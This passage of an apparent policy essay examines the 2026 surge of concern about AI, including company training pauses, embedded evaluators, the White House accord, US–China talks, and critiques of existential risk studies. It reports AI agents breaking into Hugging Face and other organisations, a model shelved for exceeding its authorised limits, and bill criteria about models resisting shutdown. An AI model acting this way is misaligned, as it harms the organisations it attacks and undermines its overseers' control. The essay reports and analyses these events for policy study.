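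### Panic and neglect after Covid-19

Public concern about pandemics has mostly followed a different pattern, which health officials call a cycle of *panic and neglect*. A disease frightens people, governments spend heavily, and then attention and funding decline before the next outbreak. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, for example, the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding in December 2014, but the country was still badly prepared for Covid-19 five years later.

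Covid was a much larger case, and nearly half of Americans named it as the country's top problem in April 2020. The US government committed about $18 billion to Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and buy vaccines, and had the first ones within a year. No group of specialists could have paid for this on its own, so mass concern can be very useful while it lasts.

Public concern about Covid didn't last long enough to get preparations for the next pandemic fully funded. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on better vaccines, tests and protective equipment, about 0.4% of Covid's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States. In March 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress approved neither plan. Governments also set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. The fund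 raised roughly $2 billion in its first year, though experts had estimated that international funding was about $10.5 billion a year short.

Downs's theory of public attention predicts that some of what Congress created in this period would survive the loss of interest. In December 2022, Congress established a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. The office opened in 2023, but by mid-2025 it had almost no staff. An institution evidently needs some continuing support from voters or politicians to outlast a crisis.

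Some of the cuts were deliberate, so neglect isn't the whole explanation either. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had worked quickly against Covid. That sum is about ten times what foundations spend in a year on preventing the worst biological catastrophes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the vaccines didn't protect well against respiratory infections, but most vaccine experts disputed this.

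## What did the alarm about AI in 2026 achieve?

Public attention to Covid faded before Congress had paid to prepare for the next pandemic. AI drew a similar burst of attention in the second half of 2026. By early December, companies had made a series of promises, the United States and China had agreed to talk, and Americans had voted against data centres in dozens of local contests, but Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI.

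### Who moved first?

Campaigners were asking for limits on AI well before the events of that summer. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on training more powerful models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

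Washington had also begun to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that on 4 June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The same month, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of these models.

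In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a safety exercise. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Twelve days later, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", with over 1,100 signatures at launch. Glass.ai had found only 373 people working full time on safety at four leading companies, so many of the signatories probably had other jobs in the industry. Their support made it harder to dismiss the warnings as the view of a few safety teams.

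The companies' own pauses began in August. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a further pause covering its most capable models. Reuters soon reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

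These pauses resemble the one flu researchers kept in 2012. They probably cost the companies money and delayed some risky work, but the people doing the work decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

On 12 September, almost seven weeks after the employees' letter, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay with nearly the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

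### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had largely kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

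METR will publish its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. METR is allowed to dispute a redaction publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

The right to publish was evidently hard to win. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

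Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that by its own account some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out, and METR's right to publish partly addresses the complaint. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its supervisor and ask it to leave. METR can say publicly that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing it.

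OpenAI was further behind. In mid-October it had still only promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### Sanders, Bannon and the super PACs

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Sanders accused Congress of being "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He also complained that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI and that the public had almost no say.

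Some very rich donors meanwhile funded both sides of the argument in the election campaign, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

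The best-known fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so these results aren't evidence that voters preferred light regulation. It spent at least $54 million, or about $1.1 million per candidate, while Public First spent more than $63 million, or about $3.7 million per candidate.

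The two networks' withdrawal is more informative. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, then largely pulled back, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) takes these figures from The Intercept, which attributes the retreat to the industry seeing how voters felt about AI and data centres. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future's explanation is that it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Both accounts could be true, but Brockman also backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which fits The Intercept's account better.

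### AI in the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. These shares can't be compared directly with the 6% who put AI among their top two issues in early summer, because the exit poll let people call any number of issues important. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher.

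The NBC figure also combines two different worries, since a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have called the issue crucial. The liberal news site Talking Points Memo had argued in September that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are distinct, though both are directed at AI. The candidates mostly talked about data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions against the centres in the platforms of the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

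When people could vote directly on data centres, they almost always voted to restrict them. One tally found 41 local measures to do so in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio, and voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* explains that some measures were bans and others only advised officials.

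It is much harder to say whether AI decided any seat. Candidates who opposed data centres were mostly Democrats, in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having one built in their area and still voted Republican. In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, changed his position and said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he lost anyway. His opponent called this a pause "in name only". Voters may have doubted him, or they may have voted on other issues.

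The issue of AI did help elect people who know the subject. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, both won House seats with help from Public First. A legislator who has written an AI law may have more influence on the next one than many voters who rank AI third among their concerns.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Each company promised four layers of checks:

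1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside.
4. A board committee that oversees the rest.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and still claim to comply. The signatories did accept that the measures might later become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

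For two months, some of these promises had no public deadlines. The White House announced dates on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. It is too early to say whether the companies have kept their word, and the accord has no penalty for those that break it.

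Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in 120 days, around the beginning of February.

### Talks with China

In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

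A warning channel is a modest idea with a good precedent, the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of talks took place.

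Trump and Xi Jinping did meet in Shenzhen that month. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes an understanding that neither country will launch a major military operation without a human involved. If that covers nuclear weapons, it could matter a great deal. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. That leaves no text that one country can accuse the other of breaking, which even the Biological Weapons Convention has.

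### Bills in Congress

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It would require large AI developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover a model that a company uses only internally, where the EU's powers are weakest.

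The bill's future is uncertain. On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include being able to break into secured systems and being able to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Some existing models may already meet the first, so Congress would have to decide how many criteria a model must meet.

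Other members want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their models, or to be liable when their agents hack someone. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate serious incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should include.

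Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These new majorities are large but still too small to pass a law that Trump opposes. With 259 and 56 seats, and every member voting, Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster.

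The table separates what binds somebody from what doesn't.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | No | The companies choose when to stop and resume |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | No | METR has had access since October |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | No | Still only a promise in mid-October |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
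| US–China incident channel | No | No public staffing plan in mid-November |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if it passes | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only if it passes | Sanders and Casar introduced it in September |
| Local votes on data centres | Some are | Voters backed nearly all the restrictions |
| Commerce Department rule on AI chips | Yes | The department issued it on 16 November |

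The chip rule deals with a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. It came during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, and its main purpose is to keep America ahead. So the binding measures in the table limit where companies can build and who can use their chips, but none requires a developer to make a model safe. Developers' existing safety duties come mainly from California and the EU, which adopted their rules before the summer.

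### Incidents, insiders or voters?

The incidents best explain the pauses. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it announced its first pause within a month, before Amodei's essay and the September polls. Its later pause also followed an incident. The employees' letter came in between and may have added to the pressure, but the break-in alone gave OpenAI reason enough to stop and look for the fault.

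Trump's testing order and the first draft of the FRONTIER Act both date from June, so incidents can't explain why Washington took up the subject. But incidents probably did influence what officials asked for, since the accord includes a specific instruction for companies to stop their models from hacking, and the channel with China is for reporting incidents.

Insiders seem to have had more influence on the form of the accord. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its third layer is a weaker version of his proposal for embedded evaluators. The resemblance may reflect his influence, although people were already discussing outside audits. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and the accord has no similar provision. Trump accepted oversight that lets the companies advance as fast as they like, and he said in the autumn that he would let nothing "control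 or stifle" the technology.

Public opinion poorly explains the timing of the federal response. More than half of Americans already supported a six-month pause on some AI development in April 2023, so if majority support alone could produce a response, it should have come earlier. It should also have been stronger, because most Americans wanted mandatory safety standards at about the time Trump signed a voluntary accord.

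The September polls can't show that voters pushed the companies into acting. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei published his essay, so its results may partly reflect the warnings. Liberals' concern has risen sharply since 2023, and insiders may have caused some of that rise.

Voters had more effect where they had a direct say or where a politician needed their support. They restricted data centres in dozens of places, and Abbott changed his policy before the election. They may influence federal law later, since the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of AI developers, told AP that she is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws.

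A group called Irreplaceable hopes to speed this up. In early December it launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million. Randall Forsberg's proposed freeze applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union, so anyone who cites it in support of an American halt on AI will have to say what China would do.

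### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some people think the companies gain from the alarm, because a warning that a product could end humanity also advertises how powerful it is. About a quarter of Americans told Politico that such warnings are marketing. Gyges suspects that embedding METR "looks like an attempt to evade oversight" by offering a weak check in place of a real one. Critics can also point to the election money. Public First and Leading the Future disagree about regulation, but NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI that rely largely on tech money.

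The marketing theory doesn't explain the pauses well. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have published an essay without delaying a training run or shelving a model. The companies also don't share one interest, since Anthropic funded one side of the campaign and OpenAI's president funded the other. It is also hard to see what over 1,100 employees would gain from marketing.

The idea that voluntary checks help companies avoid compulsory ones is more plausible, and it could be true without anyone lying. Amodei can sincerely fear the technology and still prefer an evaluator he chose to a regulator imposed on him. The commerce secretary's proposed power to suspend a model would be a good test, because a company that believes its own warnings should accept that power even if its own model might be suspended. According to AP, it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

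## What goes wrong when few institutions hold the subject?

An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator can also dismiss it. Critics see a similar problem in existential risk studies, where a few wealthy donors decide which researchers get paid. Two insiders, Cremer and Kemp, made the best-known version of this criticism in 2021. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had taken money from Elon Musk. Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Musk sat on the advisory board.

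### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think studying human extinction is vital. But they object to what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, a set of ideas that they think has dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. A total utilitarian thinks the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing, so adding happy people makes a world better. A strong longtermist thinks that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best effects on the distant future.

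People who accept all this will define existential catastrophe as anything that stops humanity from reaching its full technological potential. A billion years of peace and equality without much new technology would then count as one, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people see it that way. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. But neither survey measured public opinion, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas.

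They also argue that the field's experts are too alike. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and moral philosophers hold many of the senior positions. The panel of AI risk experts that Saeri and colleagues surveyed in 2025 was similarly narrow. Of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America or the Caribbean and two in Africa. This only partly supports the argument, because the panel covered AI risks of every kind and many of its members may have no connection to existential risk studies.

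A narrow group can choose the wrong priorities. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field looks for single hazards that could kill everyone and neglects how smaller disasters combine. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure the whole world relies on. They warn that a field searching for one all-destroying hazard "will end up writing science fiction", and they think AI became a higher priority because nobody could rule out speculative stories about it. That complaint was fairer in 2021, before AI agents had broken into real companies. But break-ins are far less severe than extinction, and estimates of extinction risk from AI are still largely guesswork.

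They also worry about the field's arithmetic. Bostrom supposed a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would then save 10³² lives on average, about 10²² times the number of people alive today. Someone who took this literally could justify killing a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects. Few people in the field would do so, and Shulman and Thornley reject such reasoning as a basis for government policy. But if the results depend so heavily on guesses, it matters a great deal which people make them.

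Cremer and Kemp's main example of a dangerous proposal is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world". Bostrom imagined that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilisation, and argued that preventing this could require worldwide surveillance. Everybody might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which "freedom officers" would monitor. He was describing a hypothetical world, but he published the paper in a policy journal, with policy recommendations, and presented the idea in a TED talk. An aspiring autocrat could use the argument to justify mass surveillance, even without believing it.

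### Twenty-eight drafts

Cremer and Kemp released the twenty-eighth version of the paper. In a post announcing it, they wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and that they had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. Some reviewers helped to improve the arguments, but others tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute, but didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

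Several grant-makers replied publicly that they were not. One said the paper would not be "a black mark" in any of their decisions, and another said whoever had predicted anger from funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund more criticism.

Both accounts could be true. Researchers may censor themselves even if no donor would punish them, because there are few donors and losing one could end a career. A rejected applicant also can't easily tell whether their criticism was the reason. But Cremer and Kemp did not name the reviewers who pressured them, so readers have only their account. The paper did eventually appear within the field, as a chapter in a 2024 anthology edited by Beard and Hobson.

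Some readers thought the paper was simply weak. It covers a great deal, and one commenter complained that it leaves out the case for *differential technological development*, or speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp answered that they meant to list open questions, and that nobody expects the field's most famous texts to answer every counterargument. That is a reasonable defence of the paper's scope, but a critic who calls a policy poorly supported should normally discuss the best argument for it.

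### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry (2023) give a more theoretical version of the fear of a surveillance state in *Existential security*, a response to the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears had proposed a security policy for the survival of humanity that would go beyond existing policies for nations and individuals. Hobson worked at the same Cambridge centre as Kemp, so this criticism also came partly from inside the field.

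*Securitisation theory* describes what happens when a leader treats an issue as a matter of security. The leader says that something people value might not survive, and claims the right to take exceptional measures on those grounds. If humanity itself might not survive, few laws or rights will seem important enough to prevent those measures.

Hobson and Corry add that a risk can justify exceptional measures for longer than a threat can. A threat is usually direct, like an army at the border, and may go away, whereas a risk is a condition that could lead to harm one day, and a government can always find more of those. They also ask who would speak for humanity. In practice it would probably be the most powerful states, and the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

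Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Cremer and Kemp point out that the danger of sudden war helped justify much greater secrecy in the United States and the president's sole power to launch them. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters in countries whose governments could use more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and countries with extensive emergency powers may differ in other ways that increase deaths.

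For AI, American policy has so far erred in the other direction, relying mostly on voluntary promises. But Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and a serious AI disaster could change the political mood just as fast. Limits on emergency powers are much easier to agree on before anybody wants to use those powers.

### When the developer employs the safety experts

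A few frontier developers employ roughly a quarter of the world's AI safety workers. These workers help decide which dangers to test for, and they see the results first. They often own shares in their employer, so a finding that delays a product can cost them money. People who think these companies should not be building advanced AI at all are unlikely to apply.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Before then, outsiders could not have concluded much from former employees' silence.

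The problem can be serious even when staff have a duty to the public. The American aviation regulator lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators found that some of these employees had known about safety problems and not told the regulator. Most safety staff at AI companies lack even that formal duty to a regulator.

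There is still a good case for having experts inside the companies. Outsiders usually can't study an unreleased model closely, and some dangers may appear before its release. Internal tests also led OpenAI to shelve a model in 2026, and many employees of AI companies have called for a slower pace. Company staff also don't dominate wider surveys of experts. Only 9 of the 227 people who told Saeri and colleagues what kind of organisation they worked for were at a frontier developer. Company experts' conflict of interest matters most for judgements that nobody else can check, such as whether a new model is safe to use inside the company.

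### Does a small field have to be representative?

Some defenders of existential risk studies see nothing wrong with the field's unusual values. They argue that people who care intensely about the distant future are bound to be over-represented in a field about extinction, just as animal lovers are in animal charities. If people with other values lead other fields, each group can work on what it cares about most. They also point out that the scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are not a cross-section of humanity, and nobody wants to replace them with randomly chosen citizens.

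This is a good defence of research but a weaker one of policy. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas a philosopher who advises a minister on extinction has no comparable check. A democracy does consult many other groups before it passes a law, which protects people from a bad law on surveillance but less from decisions inside an intelligence agency or an AI company. The division of labour also works only if the other fields have enough money, and MacArthur's exit left nuclear policy with much less.

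Most of the field's proposals don't depend on unusual values. Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would want to avoid extinction. Someone with no interest in posthumans or space colonies can still support better vaccines, arms control or tests of AI models, because these could save the lives of people alive today.

Values matter more when safety would mean giving up a technology. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp noticed that leading authors were willing to restrict dangerous biology but recommended research on safe AI instead of delaying AI. They suspected the reason was that AI, unlike risky experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future. This suspicion looks less convincing now, because the Future of Life Institute, which they list among the field's institutions, published the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Either views in the field have changed since 2021 or its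 values were always compatible with a halt.

Secrecy is sometimes legitimate, and even people who want completely open debate usually accept that nobody should publish instructions for making a biological weapon. However, Cremer and Kemp complain that effective altruists call too many things "information hazards". Their own paper contained none, and the pressure they described was about money and reputations. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria started a public debate without publishing instructions for making them.

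The hardest reply to answer is that the public neglects or misjudges rare risks. Cremer and Kemp disagree. They claim that citizens are often more cautious than their governments and that surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons. But a survey experiment published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

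Cremer and Kemp also cite mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the most able individuals. In that model, everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, but nobody can test an answer about human extinction. The model is a reason to include political scientists and engineers as well as philosophers, but it doesn't show whether ordinary citizens would estimate the danger any better.

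Another worry is that people won't engage with the subject at all. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) blames "existential fatigue", in which people turn away from risks that seem remote. The paper argues for this without measuring it, and most Americans now say they are worried about AI. But few make it a priority, so most would plausibly need some time and help before they could judge what to do about it.

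### Four remedies

The main remedies deal with different faults, so none can replace the others.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assemblies | Specialists decide for everyone which risks are acceptable | The organisers choose the question, and those in power can ignore the answer |
| Mandatory independent audits | Developers judge their own products | Experts still decide what counts as safe |
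| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who see a danger fear losing their jobs | Researchers who depend on grants can still lose them |
| More varied funding | A few donors shape the research | The new donors may think like the old ones |

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite a random sample of the population, choose members by lottery from those who accept, and give them time to hear experts and agree on recommendations. The eight residents who reviewed Harvard's DNA research in 1976 did something similar, although the city manager chose them.

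EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 participants from these volunteers, adjusting the odds to match the population on age, sex, education and politics. The adjustment evidently helped, since people with degrees made up 49% of the volunteers but only 37.5% of the final group. It could not correct for everything, because only about 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered. Acceptance rates are typically about 8% to 13%, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

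In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop it responsibly. The 40 participants made 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of content, and responsible practices. The proposals included a federal AI office and limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. But none of the headings was about losing control of AI, although most respondents were worried about it. The participants presented their work "in the hope that they will be well received", which suggests that nobody had promised to act on it.

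The proposals also included long-term funding for research, which could benefit the AI research centre that organised the assembly. Participants may have supported this without being steered, since 57% of the people surveyed already had high trust in universities and research institutes. An organisation with nothing to gain from the result would still have been a better organiser.

Companies have a stronger interest in the result. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on a Meta-sponsored forum in which people from several countries met online in groups of ten to discuss questions such as whether chatbots should be human-like and whether users should be allowed romantic relationships with them. Participants thought better of AI afterwards. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, describes a related poll with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United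 States, and notes that earlier research had also found deliberation can make people more optimistic about AI.

By contrast, people who heard a talk at Harvard in 2026 on why advanced AI would probably kill everyone became more worried. Information changes people's minds, but the direction may depend on who supplies it and what the question is. An assembly on existential risk would therefore need organisers and speakers whom both optimists and pessimists accept.

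Stanford has also run a deliberative poll that better tests the effect of the discussion itself. In October 2025, researchers compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, so it can't show how citizens would judge a risk of extinction.

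Assemblies have influenced AI companies a little. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) mentions some that organisers ran with Anthropic and OpenAI on what the public wants from AI. In one such exercise in 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on these principles and later added one of them, on disability rights, to the set it used for its Claude models. The participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model.

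There is little sign of popular demand for anything stronger. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a British petition for an assembly whose recommendations the government would have to enact. The petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. Academics are keener. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) presents another call for a citizens' assembly, with recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments.

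In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens are well placed to say how much risk society should accept, and later to review whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly placed to diagnose a technical fault, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is unsafe to share. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but a citizens’ assembly could set limits on their powers in advance. That would be a practical answer to Hobson and Corry, provided the limits were legally binding.

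### Audits and whistleblowers

Independent audits of AI developers are mostly voluntary in the United States. The FRONTIER Act would make them compulsory, but auditors could still have a reason to please the companies that pay them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

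A similar system for AI would be harder to run, because few people are qualified to test the most capable models and many of them know one another. AI also has no equivalent of a pollution limit. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety plan, but somebody else has to decide whether the plan was good enough.

Whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor misses. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. The law doesn't give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper, and it protects most staff outside safety teams less. Its results are hard to judge because the public may never hear about a problem that a company quietly fixes after a report.

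Cremer and Kemp also wanted protection for whistleblowers within effective altruism. That would help a charity employee who discovers fraud. It would do much less for an academic who fears that a donor will turn down her next application, since donors reject most applicants and don't have to explain why.

### More funders, or different ones?

To reduce that fear, Cremer and Kemp proposed breaking up the big funding bodies. Only the donors could do this, and people who fund causes they believe in are unlikely to hand their money to others who would spend it differently. Attracting new donors is more realistic. Hewlett's programme is one example, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) mentions the AI & Democracy Foundation, which started in 2026 and funds work on AI and democratic governance.

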